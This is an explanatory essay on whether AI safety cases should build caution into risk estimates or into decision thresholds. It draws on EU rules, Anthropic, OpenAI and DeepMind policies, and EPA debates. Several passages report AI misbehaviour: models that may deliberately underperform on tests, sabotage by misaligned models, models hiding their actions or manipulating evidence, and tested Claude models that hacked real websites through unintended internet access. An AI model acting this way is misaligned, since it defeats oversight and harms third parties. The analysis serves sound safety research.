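# Deliberate conservatism versus best estimates in AI safety cases

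## What are margins and best estimates, and where do they enter a safety case?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have to decide whether each new system is safe enough to release, and outsiders increasingly want to see their reasoning. One way to present it is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. If the argument quantifies risk, it needs an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. The estimate will be uncertain, often highly so. The developer can choose cautious figures, so that the estimate is probably too high, or give the most accurate figure it has and state how wrong it might be. Actuaries, toxicologists and nuclear engineers argued about this choice long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model.

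### Safety cases and thresholds

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and others adopted them later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works from a Ministry of Defence standard that requires a safety case's argument to be compelling, valid and possible to follow, and to cover a specific use of the system in a specific setting.

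*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope (which system, open to whom, with which safeguards), the objectives (what must hold for the system to count as safe enough), the arguments that the objectives hold, and the evidence for those arguments. It sketches an example for a model that anybody with a free account can use. The objective is that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside specialists who attacked the system. The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a real case built this way would be sound. The reviewer is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows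 otherwise.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases focus too much on the moment of release, whereas safety engineers in other fields keep updating the case from first design to decommissioning. Continued updating also lets a developer compare earlier estimates with what happened.

The 1 in 10 million in the sketch is a risk threshold, a level of risk stated in advance above which a developer must not proceed or must add safeguards. Risk here means the combination of a harm's probability and severity, the definition that *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave its 166 expert participants. A threshold therefore has to specify both. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray,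 Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts that to one such failure in about 114,000 aircraft years.

AI has few thresholds of that kind. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards and stand in for a level of risk. One example would be the ability to guide a science student through the synthesis of a dangerous pathogen. (Some writers count the matching safeguards as part of the threshold.) *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that capabilities are only an indirect proxy for risk but are easier for developers to measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes AI thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.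 A developer can also be cautious with a capability threshold by setting it low, but nobody can say how cautious the developer has been unless the threshold has a probability attached.

### Which number is the best estimate?

Writers on risk use "best estimate" for at least three different numbers. These are close together when the uncertainty is symmetrical but differ widely when it is lopsided. Uncertainty about rare harms tends to be lopsided because the true value cannot be below zero but can be many times higher than anyone expected.

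Take the damage from a cyber-attack, with invented figures. An analyst thinks the damage as likely to be above $10 million as below it, and sees a 5% chance that it exceeds $50 million. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies instead of adding), the candidates come out like this:

| Measure | What it is | Value | Chance that the damage is higher |
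|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most likely value | $3.8 million | 84% |
| Median | The value with half the probability on each side | $10 million | 50% |
| Mean | The average of all possible values, weighted by probability | $16.1 million | 31% |
| 95th percentile | The value with 95% of the probability below it | $50 million | 5% |

Any of the first three is a reasonable choice of "best" estimate, even though the mean is more than four times the mode. The 95th percentile is instead an upper bound, which the true value is unlikely to exceed.

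EU insurance law defines the best estimate as the "probability-weighted average of future cash-flows", which is the mean (the article is reproduced in *Calculation of technical provisions*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA). Most houses do not burn in a given year, so the mode and the median of the claims on a single fire policy are both zero. An insurer that set aside the median for every policy would have no money to pay for the fires that did happen. The mean gives the rare bad outcome weight in proportion to its probability, and an insurer can add up means across policies, which does not work with medians. So a best estimate is properly the mean, with no caution added. For a risk skewed toward rare, large losses, it is already higher than the median.

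AI risk modellers often start from another number. Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, ask each expert for a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the range contains the truth. They then treat the best guess as the mode of a fitted curve. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attacks in a year, the mean of that curve is

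mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the ends of the curve and m is the mode. A curve that runs from 1 to 15 attacks with a mode of 2 has a mean of 4. There is nothing wrong with the procedure, because the simulation carries the whole curve forward. But a reader who lifts out the best guesses and multiplies them will get a different answer from the simulation, and with curves skewed like this one the answer will be too low.

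### Chance and lack of knowledge

Two things make a risk uncertain, and they call for different treatment. Chance variation ("aleatory" uncertainty) would remain even if the analyst knew every rate exactly, so no research can reduce it. If attackers make two serious attempts a year on average, and the attempts arrive independently, about one year in seven will still pass without any, and about one in twenty will bring five or more. Lack of knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty) concerns the average itself, which might be 2 or might be 10. Better incident data would help reduce this second kind of uncertainty.

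When a harm is rare, people can easily mistake a lucky run for evidence that the risk is low. If the true risk is 1 in 50 a year, the chance of ten years in a row without the harm is still about 82%, so such a record does little to distinguish that risk from one of 1 in 1,000 a year.

The ranges that Murray and colleagues collect cover only lack of knowledge. Their simulation draws a value for each parameter and calculates the result, without adding chance variation from year to year. They say that this probably understates the total where the distribution of harm is "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme outcomes account for much of the harm, and they would model those extremes separately.

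### Explicit and implicit margins

A margin is an amount somebody adds to an estimate, or subtracts from a threshold, to allow for being wrong in the dangerous direction.

An explicit margin is stated as a separate figure, so a reader can remove it and see the best estimate. For example, the EU rule for insurers sets the money an insurer must hold against its obligations as the sum of a best estimate and a risk margin. Anyone who thinks the margin is too large or too small can dispute it without disputing the best estimate.

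An implicit margin is caution that an analyst builds into a choice of assumption, model or data without showing its size. A reader cannot tell from a bare number whether it includes such a margin. In a scenario from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a system counts as acceptable because testing and field data yield a risk score of 0.18, below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The 0.18 could be a mean, a median, or a figure already raised for safety, and the 0.25 could be the most risk the organisation would tolerate or something well below that. Depending on what the two numbers represent, the gap of 0.07 is either ample or worth very little. The paper lists confidence bounds among the uses of statistics in a safety case, but the scenario includes none.

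Hidden choices can also make estimates more optimistic. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues leave out the usual allowance for routes to harm that nobody has modelled. They also take the results of model tests as accurate, though testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform. They write that accounting for this would reveal a common cause of underestimation across all their risk models, large enough to dominate any other parameter. An estimate without deliberate caution is therefore not necessarily unbiased. Interests can also lower estimates, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

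### Where caution can enter

There are four places: the inputs, the model, the headline number, and the threshold or decision rule.

An analyst can add caution to a calculation by choosing pessimistic values for its inputs. For example, one step in a ransomware scenario by Murray and colleagues is getting malicious code to run on a small company's machines. They estimate a 50% chance of success, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warn that the source material is weak. Entering 90% instead of 50% would make that input cautious. Doing the same at every step produces stacked conservatism, where the total is far more cautious than any one step.

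Caution in the model means caution in the structure of the calculation or the assumptions behind it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues may contain an example. The developer assesses the system as if it were more capable than the version it tested, with a buffer that covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Allowing for gains the developer expects is part of a best estimate, so the buffer is a margin only to the extent that it exceeds them. Because the buffer is expressed in terms of capability, a reader can see its size but cannot subtract it from the risk.

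Once the calculation has produced a distribution of possible risks, somebody has to choose the headline number. It can be the mean, the 95th percentile, or the mean plus a stated loading, as insurers use. Any caution added at this stage is applied only once, after the calculation, and readers can see how much was added if the mean is also reported.

Finally, the decision-maker can leave the estimate as it is and either set the threshold below the level of risk that would be tolerable, or require the upper bound, not just the mean, to fall under the threshold. Risk management standards already separate setting the threshold from estimating the risk. In the sequence that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from them, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, later estimates the risk, and only then compares the two.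 The experts in the survey generally wanted thresholds to account for uncertainties, which leaves open how thresholds should do so.

Nothing prevents caution from entering at all four places, put there by different people who do not know what the others have done.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer wants to know the yearly risk that people misusing its model will cause a particular severe harm. Every figure in this example is invented. The risk is the product of four factors, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

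| Factor | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 10 |
| Share of attempts that the model materially helps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of those that get past the safeguards | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Share of those that then cause the harm | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each 95th percentile is five times the median, and the spread represents lack of knowledge, not random variation from year to year. The product of the four medians is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year. This is strictly a rate of harms per year, but a rate this small is practically equal to the annual probability. The illustrative risk threshold is 1 in 1,000 a year.

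The product of the medians is too low to be a best estimate, because a factor with this much upward spread has a mean above its median. Using the cautious value for all four factors would put the total far above the threshold, so whether the developer may release the model can depend on which number it compares with the threshold.

People who want caution built into the numbers argue that developers have reasons to underestimate risk, that reliable methods for estimating these risks do not yet exist, and that a figure that errs high protects the public when the analysis is wrong. Others prefer best estimates. They argue that hidden caution makes figures impossible to compare or correct, and that the decision-maker should choose the amount of caution openly, knowing the trade-offs.

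## What do AI rules and developers require now?

Under European rules, developers of the most capable models should leave room for error when they judge whether a model is safe enough. The rules don't specify how much room to leave or how to work it out. Developers use their own methods, and Anthropic, whose policy has the longest public record, has changed its method several times since 2023.

### The EU's safety margin

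The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers models at or near the frontier. The AI Office's *Code of Practice*, final since 10 July 2025, gives those companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The independent experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk, assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

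Measure 3.4 of the chapter requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The company may give the estimate as a probability distribution, as a cell in a grid of likelihood and impact, or as a single word such as "moderate". The measure does not specify whether the company should give its best estimate or a cautious one.

The company builds in caution at the next stage, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 it normally defines tiers for each risk, based on what models can do, with at least one tier that its own model has not reached. It then applies these criteria "incorporating a safety margin", which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model may become more capable after testing. Testers may have failed to draw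 out everything it can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate before. Somebody may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

Measure 4.1 comes closest to giving a method for setting the margin where it mentions past accuracy. A company that had kept its old estimates and compared them with what happened could base the margin on its typical error. Otherwise the company decides what margin is "appropriate", which could be a factor of 1.1 or a factor of 100.

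Measure 7.2 requires a company to send the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The regulator should therefore see the margin as a separate item. The public may not see it, because the Code commits companies to publishing only summaries of these reports, and only where necessary.

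A company can comply with the chapter even if it builds deliberate caution into its risk estimate. The natural reading, though, is that the estimate should be free of such caution and the margin should come afterwards, since the chapter separates the estimate from the decision. For example, two companies might both set a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year (the figures are invented). One reports a mean risk of 1 in 10,000 and requires its estimates to stay at least ten times below the limit. The other reports a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,200 and compares that with the limit directly. The first can point to a tenfold margin while the second seems to have almost none, although its model may be just as safe. A company could also do both, or could count some pessimistic inputs as its margin without working out how much they add.

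One of the chapter's recitals applies caution earlier in the process. It stresses the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data, and calls for companies to extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. Measure 1.1 requires companies to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind their forecasts of when they will reach the next risk tier, but Measure 3.4 has no matching requirement for the risk estimate itself.

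When the Code came out, its chairs asked the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. The size of a margin would be a good topic for that guidance, particularly since the Commission could fine these companies from August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

### Anthropic's buffer, and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the early versions defined capability levels and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready.

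A developer can break a promise like that by accident, because a model in training may pass a threshold between tests. The 2023 policy included a buffer to prevent this. Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and it aimed to design the tests to trigger when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This margin was explicit, but it was measured in effective compute, not risk.

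Anthropic did not know how to build tests that precise. It admitted in October 2024 that its evaluations in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer" (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the extra risk minimal, reasoning that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

The policy that came into force that month still required a margin but dropped the figure. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be. Anthropic also worried that fixed tests could miss new risks, or could be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". From then on, its staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold,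 supported by informal estimates of how much the model would improve with further work.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. It had not determined that the model needed them, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. Its testers could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, although they had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic applied caution in its decision rule by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold while leaving open whether it had.

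Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 with a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. So it reported its actual judgment about the threshold, and also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model in case that judgment was wrong.

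Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic no longer commits to bringing the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies do. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The new policy makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, and calls for a Risk Report every three to six months.

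Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets two standards that are not easy to reconcile. Risk Reports should be "direct, candid, and informative about how we see the risks of our systems". This seems to call for best estimates, since a figure that Anthropic has deliberately raised does not quite reflect how it sees the risk. Yet the recommendations for the industry require a developer to make a "strong argument", for example that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Once AI systems can automate research, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", including careful analysis of whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Such an argument has to persuade a sceptic, so the caution is in the burden of proof. Version 3.4 does not state how small the risk must be to satisfy that sceptic.

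Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Under the revised wording, Anthropic would not count research as dramatically accelerated if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But changes like this can add or remove caution without changing any estimate, and readers who follow only the risk ratings will miss them.

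### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a misaligned model, roughly one that acts on aims its makers would reject, uses its access inside an important organisation to make a catastrophe more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 repeated it almost word for word. In April Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and in June it published a system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card's summary gave the risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the main text.

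| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low (corrected from "low") |
| August 2026 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

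The last row comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the incidents. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Claude models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

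The August report contains a formal argument about the risk, which Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. It breaks the main part of this, the "covered" risk, into three kinds of misalignment. Each contributes

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

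and the covered risk is the sum of the three. Anthropic fills in the terms with words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present across a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

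Much of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. If they were good at it, the lack of evidence for serious misalignment would be much less reassuring.

Anthropic concludes that the covered risk is "very low" because the expected harm is low and safeguards will probably reduce it further. But in the wording Mowshowitz gives, it then rates the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty", "in an abundance of caution". On this account, the arguments still supported the old rating, but Anthropic raised it one step because it trusted them less.

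Mowshowitz points out that the covered risk excludes misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, for example by tampering with the training data. Anthropic assesses that risk separately and claims only that it is "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been below "low". The headline rating should therefore have been the same even if Anthropic had added no caution to the covered risk.

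Under Anthropic's definition, greater uncertainty can raise the risk estimate even if nobody adds a safety margin. Expected harm is a mean, and when uncertainty is skewed towards high values, more of it raises the mean even if the median stays the same. In an invented example, Anthropic's staff first think the yearly risk is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 100,000, with a 5% chance that it exceeds 1 in 20,000. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 1 in 62,000. The incidents then make them less sure, so they keep the same median but see a 5% chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 5,000. The mean rises to about 1 in 19,000, more than three times as high. "Increased uncertainty" may therefore describe a better estimate rather than an added margin. The phrase "abundance of caution" suggests that Anthropic thought of it as an addition to the estimate, but the wording is not conclusive.

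### Why the rating alone is not enough

A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic kept its estimate and added a margin, the engineered risk set the total, or the estimate itself went up. The body of the report makes the margin explicit by giving both the "very low" and the reason for departing from it. Even there, the margin's size is given only as one step on a verbal scale, which could mean a factor of two or a factor of fifty.

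Press coverage can easily lose the distinction between deliberate caution and a best estimate. Axios wrote that Anthropic had "raised its broad estimate of the risk", under a headline about rising risks. That is a fair reading of the change in rating, but it presents Anthropic's stated caution as a finding about the world. Specialists can do better, though few people who repeat the rating will examine it as closely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not.

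Another change in the same report had a different kind of cause, a discovery about Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic downgraded one of its February verdicts because the filters that block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). A rating that gets worse because a safeguard was missing calls for repairing the safeguard, while one that gets worse because the analysts have become less confident calls for better evidence.

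Anthropic has also reported an estimate separately from its uncertainty. In February it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which lets readers decide how much the uncertainty should matter. In the same form, the August rating for misalignment would have been something like "very low, but with more uncertainty than before". The February rating for novel weapons and the August rating for misalignment both use the word "low", though Anthropic reached them by different conventions.

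The scale was loose to begin with. In the February report, Anthropic rated three of its four risks "very low", though METR, an independent evaluator, found one of those ratings inadequately supported (METR, 2026). The report's summary then called each risk "low", and the June correction swapped one term for the other. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy promised reports that "quantify risk", but on a scale like this a reader can hardly tell a deliberate one-step margin from loose wording.

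The caution in the August rating was reasonable. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the claims, thinks the uncertainty would justify "low" even if he accepted all of them. Anthropic later wrote in its analysis of the incidents that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". But if the rating returns to "very low" in the next report, readers will not be able to tell from the two ratings whether the models have become safer or the analysts more confident.

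### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is cautious mostly in how it classifies models. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, each of which calls for safeguards. "High" covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers models that could open up new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

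A label of High or Critical can therefore mean either that OpenAI has found the capability or that it could not rule it out. OpenAI explained which applied to ChatGPT agent, so readers of the explanation could see the margin, but anyone who only counts labels across models will mix the two. The amount of caution also depends on the quality of the tests. When tests become too easy to rule anything out, more models will move up a level, including some that are no more dangerous than their predecessors. Anthropic already has this difficulty, and wrote in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in capability.

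Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its alert threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Its testers use early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold below these levels, so that the alert should come before a model reaches them. Under the first version, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, an approach close to Anthropic's original buffer. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction.

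This arrangement keeps more information than a raised rating, because Google can report that a model has set off the alert without claiming that it has reached the critical level. How reassuring that is depends on the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, and Anthropic was unable to measure such a distance in 2024. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2025 wanted caution applied at roughly this point. An alert threshold or an EU-style margin can add caution without changing the risk estimate, whereas in August Anthropic put its allowance for uncertainty into the rating.

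## Should caution go into the estimate or into the decision?

In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new guidelines for estimating how likely a chemical is to cause cancer. Under them, the agency's scientists estimated a "plausible upper bound" on the risk instead of giving a best estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), objected that this mixes measuring a risk, which is mostly scientific work, with deciding what to do about it, which depends on costs and values. Scientists who build caution into the estimate make part of that decision themselves, without the officials responsible for it seeing that they have done so.

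Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report a range of estimates, the chance that each is right, and the mean. Officials would then base most decisions on the mean. Keeping estimation separate from decision-making also protects the science, because officials cannot adjust an estimate to fit a policy they have already chosen.

### The expected-value argument

Suppose one set of assumptions puts a chemical's cancer risk at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Scientists give the lower figure a 90% chance of being right and the higher one 10%. The EPA would have used 1 in 10,000. The most likely figure is 1 in 100,000, but anyone who uses it ignores the chance that the risk is ten times higher. The mean takes both into account:

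0.9 × (1 in 100,000) + 0.1 × (1 in 10,000) = 1.9 in 100,000

That is about a fifth of the cautious figure and almost twice the most likely one.

In another of their examples, a person has to choose between two chemicals. Chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone who compares the worst plausible figures will choose A, since B looks ten times as dangerous. But B's mean risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so the cautious choice doubles the person's chance of getting cancer. An agency that ranks hazards by their upper bounds can set the wrong priorities for the same reason.

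Defenders of upper bounds replied that most people are averse to risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought these defenders misunderstood the term. A risk-averse person will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble. For example, many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They can do this while believing that the chance is 1 in 1,000. Risk aversion makes no difference to the choice between the two chemicals, because both have the same possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer. Someone with an unusually strong dread of cancer has even more reason to pick B.

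### When a high percentile is the right choice

The National Research Council, which advised the US government, took up the dispute in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). Its committee could not agree on how far caution should guide the choice of assumptions, so it printed two opposing appendices. Adam Finkel, a risk analyst, wrote the one in favour of caution, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*.

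Finkel's example is a traveller deciding how long to allow for the trip to the airport. She would much rather arrive ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so she plans for a slow trip. How slow depends on how much worse it is to be late. Say that each minute she falls short costs her c_u and each minute she has to spare costs her c_o. If she has allowed q minutes, F(q) is the probability that the trip takes no longer than that. Allowing one more minute saves c_u if the trip takes longer than q, and wastes c_o if it does not. She should keep adding minutes until the two balance:

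c_u × (1 − F(q)) = c_o × F(q), which gives F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If arriving a minute late is 19 times as bad as arriving a minute early, a traveller should allow for the 95th percentile of travel times, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. If it is 4 times as bad, she should allow for the 80th percentile, and if the two are equally bad, the median. The same formula applies whenever someone has to choose an amount and the loss is proportional to the error, as when an insurer decides how much money to hold in reserve or a developer decides how many staff to assign to watch for misuse.

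Even in the airport example, the caution belongs in how much time the traveller allows. McClellan and North reuse the example to show this in the opposing National Academies appendix, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They would tell the traveller that the drive normally takes about 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of delays adding 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance of it taking more than an hour. A traveller who minds being late 19 times as much as waiting can then allow up to an hour, and one who minds both equally can allow about half that. An adviser who gave only a cautious figure would have to guess how much each of them minds being late.

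### When only the mean matters

Releasing a model is often a yes-or-no decision. Say that release brings a benefit B, that the harm would cost H if it happened, and that p is the probability of the harm. If p is known, release is worth B − pH. If p is uncertain, the developer has to average over its possible values, and because H is fixed the result depends only on the mean of p. Release is worthwhile when

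mean of p < B / H

The right-hand side is the risk threshold. Aversion to catastrophe increases H and so lowers the threshold, but the mean is still the figure to compare with it.

In an invented example, release would bring $50 million and the harm would cost $100 billion, so the threshold for release is a risk of 1 in 2,000. Model X has a known risk of 1 in 4,000. Model Y has a 95% chance of posing no risk and a 5% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 200, which also gives a mean of 1 in 4,000. If the developer has to decide today, it should treat the two models alike, even though Y's worst plausible risk is ten times the threshold.

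Some decision-makers would require the 95th percentile of the risk estimate to fall below the threshold. That rule is correct if wrongly releasing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding one back, however far the risk is above the limit. A fixed legal penalty for exceeding a limit might work like that. But a model at 100 times the limit will on average do far more physical harm than one just over it, so the rule doesn't suit decisions about physical harm.

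### When the spread matters too

The release rule assumes that the developer decides once, with the information it has, about a single harm of fixed size. If any of these assumptions fails, the spread of the estimate matters.

Further testing is the clearest case. Releasing model Y today is worth $25 million on average, which is the $50 million benefit minus $25 million of expected harm. Suppose a test could reveal whether Y is harmless or dangerous. The developer would then release Y only if it were harmless, which would be worth 95% of $50 million, or $47.5 million, on average. The test is therefore worth up to $22.5 million. It is worth nothing for model X, whose risk is already known. McClellan and North argued more generally that research is most valuable where the answer would change the decision, and that officials should sometimes delay a decision to wait for it.

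Lichtenberg (1990), in *Implications of Risk Assessment Procedures for Health and Safety Policy*, argued that padded estimates push regulators towards bans and away from monitoring. With pesticides on food, for example, the danger may come from rare batches with high residues. Treating those batches as normal, as a cautious estimate does, exaggerates the benefit of a ban compared with a programme to find the bad batches. Lichtenberg accepted some caution in the risk figure, but only as an upper limit on the final result, because cautious values for each input compound.

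Testing is more valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. A developer that offers model Y through its own servers can withdraw it if signs of danger appear. If the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can copy them and the developer cannot take them back, so it has to learn about the dangers before release. An estimate with the same mean and spread might therefore justify a limited release but not publication of the weights.

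The spread also matters when many harms would happen together. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined their two chemicals as rival pesticides. Pesticide A would cause about 10 cancers a year, while B has a 5% chance of causing 100 and otherwise causes none. B causes half as many on average, but some people would still choose A because its worst case is smaller. One defence of that choice counts the loss as the square of the number of victims, which makes A's loss 100 and B's average loss 500. Nichols and Zeckhauser were very sceptical of squaring because it implies that society should do no more to prevent a million separate deaths than to prevent one accident that kills 1,000. They added that even if large accidents are disproportionately bad, that is no reason to inflate their probability.

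I agree on the last point, but an official who cares about large accidents still needs the distribution, because the average number of cancers does not show whether they come from a few large accidents or many small ones.

Nichols and Zeckhauser could set the question aside because environmental carcinogens cause scattered cases of cancer that hardly anyone can distinguish from the normal rate. AI safety cases, however, often concern single events that would kill a thousand or more people.

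Harms can also cluster when several estimates share a mistake. The National Research Council gives the example of two parts of a nuclear plant that both lack a washer because the same new employee assembled them. Suppose a developer releases ten models, each with a mean risk of 1 in 1,000 (again, the figures are invented). If the risks are known and independent, the chance of two or more harms is about 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the developer's method is wrong, in which case every model's risk is 1 in 10, and a 99% chance that none of the models poses any risk. Each model's mean risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of two or more harms rises to about 1 in 380.

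### An upper bound can be too low

Doubt about the model behind an estimate can matter more than doubt about its inputs. The National Research Council found that choosing between plausible models of how cancer depends on dose could change the estimated risk by a factor of 1,000 or more. When models differ that much, even a high percentile calculated from one of them can understate the risk.

Suppose that a risk is 1 in a million if the favoured theory is right, which has a probability of 97%, and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The 95th percentile is 1 in a million, because the bad case lies entirely in the top 3%. But the mean is

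0.97 × (1 in 1,000,000) + 0.03 × (1 in 100) ≈ 3 in 10,000

or about 300 times the 95th percentile. Against a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the supposedly cautious figure passes with a hundredfold margin and the mean fails. If the developer used the 98th percentile instead, its figure would jump to 1 in 100. Chemical B is a borderline case of the same kind, since its 95th percentile is zero and its 96th is 1 in 1,000.

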